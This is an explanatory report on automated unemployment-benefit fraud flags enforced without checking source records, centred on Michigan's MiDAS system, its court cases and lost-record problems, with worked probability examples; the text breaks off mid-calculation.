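# Automated benefit flags enforced without a check of the source records

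## Flags, findings, debts and the records behind them

Agencies that pay unemployment and welfare benefits use software to identify people who may have been overpaid. In several countries, agencies billed these people and took their tax refunds or part of their wages without checking the software's output against the payslips, forms or files that could have shown it was wrong. Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt scheme are the best-known cases. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Like most of the other systems, it applied fixed rules to large files.

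### Paying first and checking later

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time after a job loss. In the United States, the states, the District of Columbia and two territories run 53 programs under federal oversight. Each program must certify every claimant's eligibility week by week, a burden that Isaacs and Whittaker (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance*, call unique among income support programs. A claimant who works a few shifts may be entitled to a different amount that week.

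States must also pay quickly. In *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that agencies must pay benefits as early as they can manage once worker and employer have both had a chance to speak. In *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), the US Department of Labor applied this to people already drawing benefits, whom the state must presume eligible until it formally decides otherwise. If a doubt arises during a claim, the state has at most seven to ten days to settle it or pay, according to the department's questions and answers, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*.

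State wage records often hold only a total for each quarter, so the figures that could confirm or contradict a weekly claim tend to arrive after the agency has paid it. *Overpayments*, from the Illinois Department of Employment Security, describes a common case in which a claimant omits or understates wages on a weekly claim and the agency receives the corrected figure later.

Agencies use data matches, which are computer comparisons of two sets of records that produce flags where the records disagree or overlap. The oldest version in unemployment insurance is the "post-audit", which a federal regulation reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller defines as matching wage-record files against benefit payments for the same period. A newer version compares claims with directories of people whom employers have just hired. In 2011 guidance, the Department of Labor named unreported or under-reported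 earnings as the main cause of overpayments. It recommended the new-hire match as one of the most effective remedies, provided the agency contacted the claimant immediately after a flag. Isaacs and Whittaker report that the estimated rate of improper payments (too much or too little) was above 10% in 14 of the 18 years before their report.

### Overpayments and fraud penalties

An overpayment is benefit money that the agency says a person received without being entitled to it. The definition includes "the agency says" because an overpayment is the agency's conclusion, which can be mistaken. The National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2023), a US advocacy group for workers, likewise defines an overpayment as something a state agency finds.

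An overpayment need not involve wrongdoing. The Washington Employment Security Department's *About overpayments* gives the example of someone who draws benefits and then receives wages for the same week. Overpayments can also occur when an employer wins a dispute over why a job ended, or when the agency makes an error. Fraud is a subset of overpayments and generally requires a knowing and willful act, or the concealment of facts that matter to the claim. States differ in how much evidence of fraud they require, so, as Isaacs and Whittaker note, one state may class as fraud what another would class as an honest mistake.

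When an overpayment is labeled fraud, federal law requires a penalty of at least 15% of the overpaid amount on top of repayment, and states may set a higher one. The Department of Labor's *Overpayments*, a comparison of state laws, lists Michigan's penalty as 100% for a first instance and 150% for a second. A person overpaid $1,000 would therefore owe $1,150 for a first instance in a state at the federal minimum and $2,000 in Michigan. Many states can waive repayment for people who were not at fault, although the overpayment finding remains in place. The same comparison lists eleven jurisdictions with no waiver provision.

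### From flag to collection

Dana, an invented claimant, works in a shop for the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and earns $2,600. She then loses the job and draws $300 a week in unemployment benefit for the remaining eight weeks, $2,400 in all. She reports everything correctly.

A flag is a software-generated mark that a person's record may contain an error or fraud. Dana gets one when the agency matches its payments against quarterly wages, because she had both wages and benefits in the same quarter. The flag is accurate about that overlap and gives the agency a reason to look, so the data behind it need only be good enough to justify a question. The UK Cabinet Office, which sends data matches to councils, health bodies and other participants, likewise states in its *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* that nobody can assume fraud, error or any other explanation until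 someone has investigated, and that the investigation requires human decision-making.

A determination is the agency's formal decision that a person was ineligible, received too much or committed fraud. It requires far more evidence than a flag. Dana's flag does not show whether she earned anything in the eight weeks she claimed, which is the one fact that matters. The Department of Labor tells states to seek weekly earnings from both the employer and the claimant, even when the hit came from that employer's own wage report. If neither replies and the state holds only a quarterly total, it has too little evidence to find an overpayment for any given week. A state may stop further payments to someone who ignores a request for information, but the lack of a reply does not prove that the state overpaid that person in earlier weeks.

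Software has a small role at this stage. In its 2015 letter, the Department of Labor barred automated determinations made without staff input. Its later questions and answers allow one for a non-fraud overpayment if the claimant had proper notice and did not respond, and if the employer or another party has supplied enough information to establish that there was an overpayment and how much it was for each week. The department still requires agency staff to decide fraud, because it depends on credibility and intent. Whether the determination is automated or made by staff, the claimant must get a written notice with the facts, the reasons and the legal basis.

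The debt is the total of the overpayment, any penalty and any interest that the agency then records the person as owing. If the agency wrongly finds against Dana for all eight weeks and adds the minimum fraud penalty, her balance is $2,400 + $360 = $2,760. A debt should be based on a determination that names the weeks and amounts, on correct arithmetic, and on a decision about any waiver the person has requested.

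Collection means taking the money. An agency may deduct it from later benefits, sue, take a tax refund (a tax refund intercept) or obtain an order that makes an employer pay over part of the worker's wages (wage garnishment). Collection should rest on a debt that still stands, against the right person, who has had notice and a chance to contest it. NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Overpayments and Waivers Definitions* describes recovery as starting once a determination is final and the state has not granted a waiver. But federal guidance lets states begin as soon as they have issued the determination, before the appeal period ends and even before the notice has reached the claimant, unless state law forbids it or the time for requesting a waiver is still running. An agency can take a federal tax refund only if the debt is final and came from fraud or a failure to report earnings, so which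 refunds it can take also depends on the label it chose at the determination stage.

Many debts are never collected. The Department of Labor's *Pandemic Overpayments Established and Recovered by State*, which uses state reports up to April 2026, shows that states had recorded about $62.6 billion of overpayments across three pandemic programs, recovered about $5.5 billion and waived about $13.7 billion. The department is still reconciling those reports with the states, so the totals may change. It also reminds states that they must collect an overpayment once they have established it. A collections officer who follows that instruction has good reason to start from the balance on the screen.

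### Source records, derived records and checks

Dana's payslips, her employer's weekly payroll report and the claim forms she submitted are source records, the original evidence of a fact. The quarterly wage total, the flag, the fraud status on her file and the $2,760 balance are derived records, which someone computed or copied from other records. Nobody could run a benefit system without derived records, but each one leaves out some information. The quarterly total, for example, shows how much Dana was paid but not which weeks the pay was for.

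Reconciliation means comparing a derived record with the source records and resolving any difference before acting on the derived record. In Dana's case, this takes a caseworker a few minutes. The caseworker compares her payslips with the list of weeks she claimed, sees that the last payslip covers week five and the first benefit payment covers week six, and closes the case.

An independent check is a review that uses evidence or judgement the flag did not use and that can stop the action. It is broader than reconciliation because no document can settle some questions, such as whether a claimant meant to mislead. Both parts of the definition are necessary. A reviewer with full power to close Dana's case who looks only at the flag and the quarterly total will confirm the mistake. The refund intercept will still go ahead if a clerk discovers the mistake by telephoning the shop but has no power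 to halt it.

The Department of Labor asks for much the same, which it calls "independent verification". A state must verify a match with information from a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and checking it against another database is not enough. Going back to an employer that first reported a quarterly total can still provide new evidence if the employer now gives a list of weeks, because the flag never used that detail.

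Source records can also be wrong, since an employer can enter the wrong week or a claimant can forge a payslip. They are still worth checking because the people who know the facts can see errors in them, whereas an error in a derived record may be in a field that neither Dana nor her employer ever sees.

### The failure pattern

In this failure, people or software at a later stage treat an earlier stage's output as established fact, and nobody at any stage goes back to check the source record. Both must be true for a case to count.

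In Dana's case, the agency's software would turn the flag into a determination that she worked while claiming. The accounts system would turn that determination into a balance, and the collections unit would turn the balance into a request for her tax refund. The collections unit might get the name, amount and form right, and its staff still couldn't find the error by checking their own work. The error was made earlier, when work and benefits in the same quarter were treated as if they fell in the same weeks. A payslip would show the mistake, but no one has asked for it.

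Three other situations resemble this one. The most common is a false alarm that someone catches in time. *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (The Guardian, 2024) reported official figures on UK housing benefit claims that an automated system at the Department for Work and Pensions had marked as potentially high risk. Over three years, two-thirds of those claims were legitimate. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, called the reviews intrusive and put the cost of the needless ones at about £4.4 million. The department had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of reviewed cases were receiving the wrong amount, so the system did far worse in use than in the pilot. The reviews harmed people who had done nothing wrong, but they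 also separated the legitimate claims from the others.

A harsh legal penalty for a correct finding is also a separate complaint. Suppose Dana had worked during two of the weeks she claimed and knowingly hidden it, and a caseworker had established this from her payslips and an interview. A state with a 100% penalty would charge her twice the benefits she received for those weeks. Some may think the penalty excessive, but only the legislature could lower it, since the finding is correct and more checking wouldn't change it.

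An incorrect flag that nobody acts on can sit in a queue for years without costing anyone money. It is harmless only while it stays a flag. An agency that later clears its backlog by turning old flags into determinations in bulk would create the pattern this report describes.

### Why copies add no evidence

A flag can look well supported once it has spread to other records. The benefit file, the fraud register, the debt ledger, the collections list and the tax authority's offset file may all show that Dana owes money, but the last four derive from the benefit file.

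The arithmetic is short. The numbers here are illustrative. Take 100 flagged people, of whom the agency really overpaid 20. Evidence changes the odds of overpayment by this rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if overpaid ÷ chance of the evidence if not overpaid)

Before anyone checks other databases, the odds that the agency really overpaid a flagged person are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A database that copies the flag shows it for every flagged person, whether or not the agency overpaid them, so its likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Checking five such databases multiplies the odds by 1 five times, so the chance of a real overpayment stays at 20%.

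If one independent check replaces the copies, and it keeps 95% of the true cases and clears 90% of the false ones, the list will hold 19 of the 20 true cases (20 × 0.95) and 8 of the 80 false ones (80 × 0.10). The chance that a case still on the list is true is then 19 ÷ (19 + 8), or about 70%. The odds rule gives the same answer, since 0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.10) = 2.375, and odds of 2.375 are a probability of about 70%.

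| | Really overpaid | Not overpaid | Chance that a listed person was overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flag repeated in five databases | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flag plus one independent check | 19 | 8 | about 70% |

The check misses one person whom the agency did overpay. It also leaves 27 people on the list, of whom 8 owe nothing, so only about 70% of those still listed owe money. A second check of the same quality would raise that figure to about 96%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. A second reviewer who works from the first reviewer's notes will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

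Real databases are seldom pure copies of each other, and when two bodies gather their data separately, agreement between them is some evidence that a match is correct. As a point about probability, then, the federal rule that a second database can never verify a match looks too strict. But a second database helps less in practice, because the databases available to an agency often lack the same fact. A new-hire directory can show when Dana started at the shop, and the wage file can show what she earned in the quarter, but neither has her pay for week six.

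## How Michigan's MiDAS system went from flag to garnishment

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency collects unemployment taxes from employers and pays benefits to people out of work. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The stated goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of a state audit.

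The agency was also short of money. Michigan's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around the same time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) attributes the purchase to these pressures.

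### The tender and the contractors

Five claimants later sued the contractors and several agency officials, and evidence from the lawsuit shows how the system came about. Around February 2010 the state hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, to run the office that would oversee the project, and also relied on it to develop the tender. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (March 2021) quotes the tender's requirement that the new system "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". If a claimant or employer had not answered a questionnaire, the system also had to issue a decision based on whatever information the agency already held.

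Michigan therefore ordered software that could decide cases without a person, which is called auto-adjudication, and make default findings, which are determinations against people who did not answer in time. The agency's own rules treated silence as fraud. The quoted wording did not require this, because a decision on existing information can go in the claimant's favor if the information is thin.

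FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract on August 29, 2011 to adapt its ready-made GenTax package. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the company configured almost all of MiDAS, trained the staff who would use it and built the templates for its letters. The agency supplied the logic trees, which are fixed sets of if-then rules that lead from recorded answers, or a failure to answer, to a determination. Clayton Tierney, who ran the project for the agency, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. Some witnesses said FAST employees were on the team that drafted the questionnaires and notices, but other testimony was that no contractor had any part in the wording. The court left that dispute for trial.

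CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive. It also recommended offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, and averaging a person's earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. But CSG proposed safeguards as well. It wanted the questionnaire's title to make clear that it was about fraud, the questionnaire to show the possible overpayment and penalty, and an examiner to review each decision the software recommended. The agency adopted the averaging but not the clearer wording or the examiner's review.

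Both firms argued that the agency was responsible for any harm because it set the policies. The district court refused to dismiss either firm. The claims against them were still pending in June 2023, when the Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, issued a later ruling in the case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

A case could begin when MiDAS detected a mismatch between the wages an employer had paid and a claimant's eligibility for benefits, or when an employer protested. Randstad, a staffing company, objected that its former employee Patti Jo Cahoo had quit voluntarily, and an agency examiner later opened a fraud case against her. State law then gave the agency six years to make a fraud determination, so the search could go back years.

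MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. This was the only step staff could not carry out. "Green" claimants, who had chosen electronic messages, had 10 days to answer through an online account, and those who used paper had 14 days.

A typical form stated that there was a question about the claimant's eligibility and that the agency would decide on available information if it received no reply. It also listed the penalties for intentional misrepresentation. It did not give the facts behind the suspicion or disclose that the agency would treat silence as intentional fraud. The agency's previous questionnaire had done both.

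Claimants answered mainly by ticking boxes. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) reproduces the questions from the claimants' complaint, whose allegations the judges had to accept as true at that stage. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Another asked why the claimant had expected to qualify and offered eight reasons, including needing the money, reporting net instead of gross pay, and not understanding how to report earnings.

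After the parties had exchanged evidence, the district court found that certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied intent. A claimant who confused net with gross pay could therefore tick "no" to the question about intent, tick the net-pay reason, and still receive a fraud finding if the agency's rules counted that reason against her. The court did not list which answers had this effect, but the complaint alleged that any affirmative answer did.

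If no answer arrived in time, the logic tree led to a default finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. This could happen within two weeks. Khadija Cole's first questionnaire went out on October 3, 2014, and the fraud determination followed on October 16. Her second went out on February 12, 2015, with another determination on February 26.

MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant meant to mislead the agency. It worked from a discrepancy, ticked boxes and the number of days that had passed. Claimants who lied, misread a payslip or never opened the message can all produce the same inputs. To tell them apart, an agency needs evidence of what the claimant knew at the time, such as an interview or a written explanation. The form let claimants add a statement and evidence, as the Sixth Circuit pointed out in 2023, but a person would have had to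 read them.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had directed the agency and later headed its policy group, testified that he repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud. He wanted substantial evidence behind each finding. He said nobody acted on his advice. The record does not show which director received it.

### What "batch" shows in a case file

Each file had a screen listing the stages of the case, such as "pending fact finding", "determination issued" and "issue closed". The screen marked each stage with the username of the employee who had changed it, or with the word "batch" if MiDAS had changed it automatically. Automated fraud determinations usually ran at night.

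The district court went through the files of all five claimants:

| Claimant | Who opened the case | What the evidence shows after that |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | An examiner | An agency witness credited an examiner with the determination but had not seen the screen of stages |
| Kristen Mendyk | An employee | "Batch" from adjudication to closure, within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. |
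| Khadija Cole | Employees | "Batch" from adjudication to closure, within seconds |
| Michelle Davison | An employee | Employees' names at every stage except one |
| Hyon Pak | An employee, who typed in his old handwritten answers | "Batch" about four hours later, though an employee swore that she had decided the case |

The word "batch" is direct evidence that software changed the status, but weaker evidence that software made the decision, because an employee could have reviewed the file first. That is hard to believe in Mendyk's and Cole's cases, where the review would have had to take only a few seconds. But the district court dismissed Pak's claim in March 2021 because staff had handled his case and had his written explanation, and the word "batch" did not by itself prove otherwise.

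An employee's name on a fraud determination does not prove that anyone checked it independently, because staff could make determinations by applying the same logic trees as the software. In Davison's case, staff also followed the software's timetable. The agency mailed her a questionnaire on October 8, 2014, and a determination that she was ineligible 14 days later, on October 22. That determination came back undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address by telephone on December 29, but it never resent the questionnaire, and it issued a fraud determination on January 15, 2015. An employee who treats a failure to reply as fraud has no more evidence than the software had.

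The complaint went further, alleging that no human took part in fraud determinations between October 2013 and August 2015. Many accounts of MiDAS repeat this as fact, but it does not fit these five files, because an employee opened every case. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a case could reach a fraud finding without anyone examining the facts.

### Two notices, a penalty and 30 days

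After a default finding, MiDAS sent three documents. Two had the same title, "Notice of Determination", and form number, 1302, but different contents. One explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the claimant, for example because she had quit her job. The other stated the fraud finding without giving reasons, and ended benefits on any active claim. The third, a "List of Overpayments", gave the amount the agency sought.

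That sum included a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500:

penalty = 2 × overpayment, if the overpayment is below $500

penalty = 4 × overpayment, if the overpayment is $500 or more

Cahoo's overpayment was $7,095, and her penalty was four times that, or $28,380. The total was $35,475, although the December 2020 opinion prints $34,475. A claimant at the higher penalty rate owed five times the disputed benefits in all. The rate rose sharply at $500, so the total owed was $1,497 on a $499 overpayment but $2,500 on a $500 one.

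Michigan has since lowered the penalty. At the current rate of 100% for a first instance, Cahoo would have owed $14,190. Some bills from the MiDAS years do not fit the formula. Davison's bill listed $6,222 in benefits and only $740 in penalties, and the court did not explain the difference.

The claimant had 30 days to contest the finding. Under state law she could ask the agency for a redetermination, then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state appeals commission and finally a court. The notices gave the 30-day limit but not the fact that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline because the agency made errors in notifying them.

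If nobody objected within 30 days, the finding became final. A claimant who missed both deadlines could go from questionnaire to final debt in as little as 40 days (10 + 30) if paperless, or 44 if using paper. Some cases took much longer. Cahoo's questionnaire was dated May 2014 and her determination May 2015.

### From the demand letter to the paycheck

After the appeal period, MiDAS issued Form 1088, a letter demanding the overpaid benefits, the penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS sent tax refund intercepts to the Internal Revenue Service and the State of Michigan. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

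Garnishment therefore came last, after notices and a chance to appeal. Many descriptions of MiDAS leave out these steps, partly because of how the lawsuit developed. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the case continue on the allegation that the agency cut off benefits immediately, without adequate notice or hearing beforehand. But by 2023 the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of the four remaining claimants a questionnaire and notices, that none had lost benefits they were then drawing, and that the loss of money came months or years later. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

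Unless the claimant appealed, no one had to examine the facts before the agency took the money. Missing the deadline to answer the questionnaire led to a fraud finding, and missing a second deadline turned that finding into a collectible debt. State law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, but MiDAS could complete a case without their involvement.

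### The collection and bankruptcy units

The agency had separate teams for deciding cases and collecting debts. Tierney testified that a file went to collections once there was a determination that someone owed money and the 30 days had run out. Since 1999, Debra Singleton had led the unit that collected benefit overpayments. According to the district court's March 2021 opinion, her unit was not responsible for whether a determination was right or for how much a claimant owed.

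MiDAS did much of the unit's work, including mailing monthly statements, setting up payment plans and starting tax refund intercepts. Singleton's staff mostly made and answered telephone calls and checked whether people were paying. They also took part in garnishments by establishing that a claimant had fallen behind, sending a letter saying the agency intended to garnish, and negotiating a payment plan if the claimant asked for one.

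A claimant who called the unit to dispute the finding had to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between toll-free numbers. The judge called this "inane and frustrating" but found it irrelevant to the legal claim. Singleton had no power to stop collection, and she testified that she did not know about the problems with MiDAS until 2017. The judge dismissed the claims against her because nobody had shown that she knew of the problems and ignored them, or that she had taken part in denying anyone a fair process.

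Bankruptcy was another chance for someone to review the fraud finding. People who file under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code ask a court to cancel most of their debts, while those who file under Chapter 13 follow a repayment plan. A creditor can ask the court to exclude a debt that arose from fraud, so the agency's fraud label on an overpayment could determine whether the person still owed it after bankruptcy.

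Doris Mitchell managed the agency's bankruptcy unit. When notice of a bankruptcy arrived, her staff entered it to stop collection. They restarted collection if the court dismissed the bankruptcy and wrote off the debt if the court canceled the debt. They prepared a file for the state attorney general's office in Chapter 7 cases that involved fraud, unless the claimant had already paid a standard settlement. They referred every Chapter 13 case with a balance, whether or not it involved fraud.

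Mitchell described this work as largely clerical. Her staff assembled the documents without reviewing them, and the unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was false. She had no training in assessing fraud and did not know about auto-adjudication. The attorney general's lawyers decided whether to oppose a claimant in court, without any recommendation from her unit. They could have examined the basis for the finding, but the opinion contains no evidence about what they checked.

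Cahoo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on September 22, 2016. On January 4, 2017, the agency filed a complaint asking the court not to cancel her debt, alleging that she had committed fraud. Around February 3, she received a redetermination after a review that the state had agreed to in another lawsuit. By her account, it reversed the agency's fraud finding.

### Kristen Mendyk's case

Mendyk drew unemployment benefits from July 2, 2011 to March 31, 2012. She had chosen to receive letters by mail at an address in Saint Charles, Michigan, where her ex-husband lived. She testified that she moved out in 2011, returned from March to June 2014 and then left again. She accepted that she was responsible for keeping the address current.

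After an employer protested, the agency mailed her a questionnaire on July 20, 2012, before MiDAS was in use, and another on November 4, 2013. She answered neither. The agency mailed fraud determinations to the same address on November 4 and 12, 2013, and on January 15, 2014.

One determination went out on the same day as the second questionnaire and another eight days later, so neither can have been based on a missed 14-day deadline for that questionnaire. They may have been based on a missed deadline for the 2012 questionnaire, but the court did not match determinations to questionnaires. An agency witness who reviewed the file concluded that an examiner had made the decisions. The judge found it curious that the witness had not addressed the late-night "batch" entries.

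On February 25, 2014, the agency sent Mendyk a statement for $32,748, made up of $9,355 in overpaid benefits, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest. Starting in May 2014, the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

The district court's December 2020 opinion gives two end dates for these seizures. In its account of the facts they continue until July 2016, but its legal analysis places them "between May and July 2014". One of the agency's returned letters, from 2014, sought $30,080 and came back no earlier than December 30 of that year. If the agency had taken the full $5,983.71 by July 2014, the balance would have been about $26,800 before any new interest. The letter therefore fits the 2016 date better, but it does not settle the question without the account history.

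The agency reconsidered Mendyk's case because of a federal review of MiDAS and mailed her a redetermination on October 12, 2016. That letter came back too. She filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy on December 16, and the agency filed a complaint opposing her. On April 12, 2017, she agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. She admitted to fraud and to owing $23,304.70, and the state agreed to treat the debt as satisfied once she had paid $6,793.70. Together with the money already taken, that comes to $12,777.41, or $3,422.41 more than the original overpayment.

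Mendyk said she learned of the fraud determinations only in 2017, when she tried to file a new claim, but she had logged into her online account regularly since January 10, 2014, and had listed the debt in her bankruptcy papers. The district court concluded that she knew of the agency's actions before she filed for bankruptcy. It did not decide exactly when she found out, a date that could determine whether she sued in time.

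She also conceded that she had misreported her wages, but maintained that it was a mistake. A caseworker who compared her claim forms with her payslips might well have confirmed the overpayment. The untested part of the finding was intent, and the penalty, which made up 69% of the February 2014 balance, depended on it. Her later admission of fraud is weak evidence of what she had intended in 2011 and 2012, because she made it in a settlement that reduced her debt by about 71%, which gave her good reason to sign whether or not she had meant to mislead anyone.

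### The August 2015 shutdown

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, had the software's automatic fraud determinations switched off around August 2015. She testified that employees had alerted her to fraud findings on issues where she had not seen them before, such as late filing or registration problems. These issues can lead to an overpayment but do not normally involve fraud. Tierney testified that he and Geskey had investigated an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and found none.

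The agency stopped making automated fraud determinations before the first known federal warning. On September 4, 2015, an official at the Department of Labor wrote to Moffet-Massey that fraud determinations required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make them. A week later she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In November the department formally found that the agency's automated determinations had violated those rules.

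That fall the agency also announced that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Staff could still apply the logic trees themselves after the automatic determinations were switched off. The district court found no evidence that Moffet-Massey had done anything about the rule that treated silence as fraud.

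Even after the shutdown, the state kept collecting on determinations that MiDAS had already issued. It agreed to suspend these collections only later, when it settled another lawsuit. In 2016 the agency intercepted Hyon Pak's federal tax refund to pay a debt from December 2014, and it later reversed the fraud determinations behind that debt.

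## Records that were lost or that the software could not read

A caseworker can check a flag against the source record only if she can find the record. In Michigan, evidence that would have cleared a claimant was sometimes lost or in a place where MiDAS could not use it. The Detroit Free Press found this in 2017 in appeal decisions and internal papers obtained under the state's Freedom of Information Act. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that as early as the spring of 2014, claimants were showing judges documents that disproved fraud charges. They had already sent those documents to the agency, which had not considered them.

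The newspaper described a major glitch in importing data, but its cases involve three faults, each of which needs a different repair. Some records disappeared or became unusable when the agency moved off its old mainframe. Others arrived by fax or mail and went into an archive that MiDAS could not read. In at least one case, the agency could produce the record at the hearing but had not used it before finding fraud.

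### Records from the old mainframe

Data conversion means copying records from an old system into the format of a new one. The conversion can copy an entry without its source document. The new system then holds an allegation, such as unreported earnings in a certain week, without the letter or form that could confirm or refute it.

In May 2014, two staff members were handling the earned-income cases carried over from the old system. CSG, the agency's consultant, wrote that for these cases "source documentation is often no longer available to support the issue" on the claim. The missing documents might have supported either the agency or the claimant. In September 2014, almost a year after the launch, CSG reported that tasks from the old system made up 33% of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue.

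That 33% is a share of tasks, not of cases with missing documents. CSG named converted data as only one reason the old tasks were harder. The May report shows that people worked on at least some of these cases, so a missing document did not always lead directly to an automated finding.

The clearest example of a lost record appears in an order of May 28, 2015 by Colleen Mamelka, a supervisor in the office where the state's administrative law judges work. She took a June 2013 appeal away from a judge and returned it to the agency. The agency had made its decision in the old system, and she wrote that it was "unable to be re-created for purposes of scheduling a hearing", so there was no decision for a judge to review. Her wording doesn't show whether the data no longer existed or the agency couldn't retrieve it.

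Angelica Haney, a seasonal worker, listed two dependents on a claim she filed on June 21, 2013. The dependents helped her qualify for some of her benefits, but the agency left them out and denied her claim. When Judge Carl Ratliff overturned the denial in August 2014, he noted that nobody could locate the agency's determination of June 23, 2013 "because it predates MiDAS". If that determination omitted the dependents, MiDAS, which went live more than three months later, can't have caused the mistake, and the conversion to it would only have made the mistake harder to trace.

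In both cases the agency lost access to old decisions, but neither was a fraud case, so they are not evidence that the loss led to a fraud finding.

Gregory Saltzman's case did involve a fraud accusation, and the newspaper presented it as another case of missing records, but it is poor evidence of a fault in the conversion to MiDAS. Saltzman opened a new claim on October 27, 2013, after his old one ran out, and did not register for work, which claimants must do to be eligible. The agency paid him through February 2014 anyway, then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. Asad Dabas, an agency examiner, told Judge Marten Garn that the system had missed the lack of registration "in the transition from the old claim to the new claim". Dabas was describing a change of claims, and MiDAS was already running when it happened.

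Dabas had also found signs of a redetermination on the fraud question and of an appeal, but he could not find the redetermination itself. Since it apparently concerned the new claim, the agency must have written it after MiDAS went live, so the move from the mainframe can't explain why it was missing. The case did not depend on it. Garn threw out the fraud finding on June 19, 2014 because no claimant improves his chance of benefits by failing to register. He wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Saltzman may still have been overpaid, but if so, it was because of the agency's error.

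### Faxed forms in the FileNet archive

Nathan Gazza, of Marquette, faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in FileNet, its archive for scanned documents. The agency then found that he had committed fraud. Judge Elizabeth Haugen reversed that finding on January 6, 2015, writing that MiDAS "cannot read documents that are scanned into FileNet, so the information was never processed".

CSG had reported about four months earlier that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS". This is the best documented of the three faults, because both a judge and the agency's consultant described it. They may disagree about its extent, since CSG's wording leaves open that some documents got through. Another judge, Nancy Bondar, dismissed a fraud allegation on July 24, 2014 because of the system's "inability to read fact-finding information". She could have meant the archive or the conversion.

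A logic tree needs a value in a field, such as "yes" under "reply received", but a scanned page is only a picture. Someone has to type the value in, or software has to extract it. An agency employee typed in Hyon Pak's old handwritten answers, but he still received four fraud determinations the same day. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, he had answered three questionnaires within two days of their mailing, then ignored two more that he took for duplicates. Entering a claimant's answers helps only if the rules or a person then gives them proper weight.

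The archive problem would not have gone away as old cases closed, because new faxes and letters kept arriving. A simple change could have partly fixed it. Whenever staff scanned a page into a claimant's file, MiDAS could have received a marker that a document had arrived. Without having to interpret the page, the software could then have delayed any default finding until a person had read it.

### A resignation the agency knew about

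Robert Kester, a landscaping worker from the Mason area, quit his job in August 2013 and told the agency so. The agency denied him benefits, since people who quit usually don't qualify, and also found that he had committed fraud. At his hearing, the agency's representative confirmed that he had reported the resignation accurately and conceded that there was no fraud. Judge Winston Wheaton threw out the finding on April 29, 2014 and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system".

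MiDAS could have found fraud even with access to Kester's report, contrary to the newspaper's reasoning, because a logic tree uses only the fields specified in its rules. If the rule covered only whether a questionnaire had come back on time, the report would not have changed the finding. The judge's word "glitch" fits either a missing report or a rule that didn't use it. The agency could confirm the report by the time of the hearing, so the information still existed, and checking it before sending the fraud notice would probably have ended the case. A better import of old data would not have helped if no rule required staff or software to check it.

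### Unknown and false

Suppose that the field for a questionnaire reply is empty in the record of Dana, the invented shop worker. She may have ignored the questionnaire or never received it. She may also have answered it, and the conversion dropped her answer or the agency filed it in an archive. Until someone finds out which happened, the correct value is "unknown".

Databases mark a missing value as null, which is different from both "no" and zero. A rule with only two outcomes cannot treat null separately. For example, the rule "if the claimant has explained the discrepancy, close the case; otherwise, find fraud" sends every blank to the fraud outcome, including blanks that the agency itself created. The rule treats a lost record as proof of fraud even if nobody decided that it should. Michigan's rules did much the same when no questionnaire answer was on file in time.

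Lost replies also weaken whatever evidence silence provides. In this made-up example, an agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 people, of whom 200 meant to mislead it. Of those 200, 60% don't reply. Of the other 800, 40% don't reply, perhaps because they have moved. The system then loses a share L of the replies that do arrive. The chance that a person's record is blank is:

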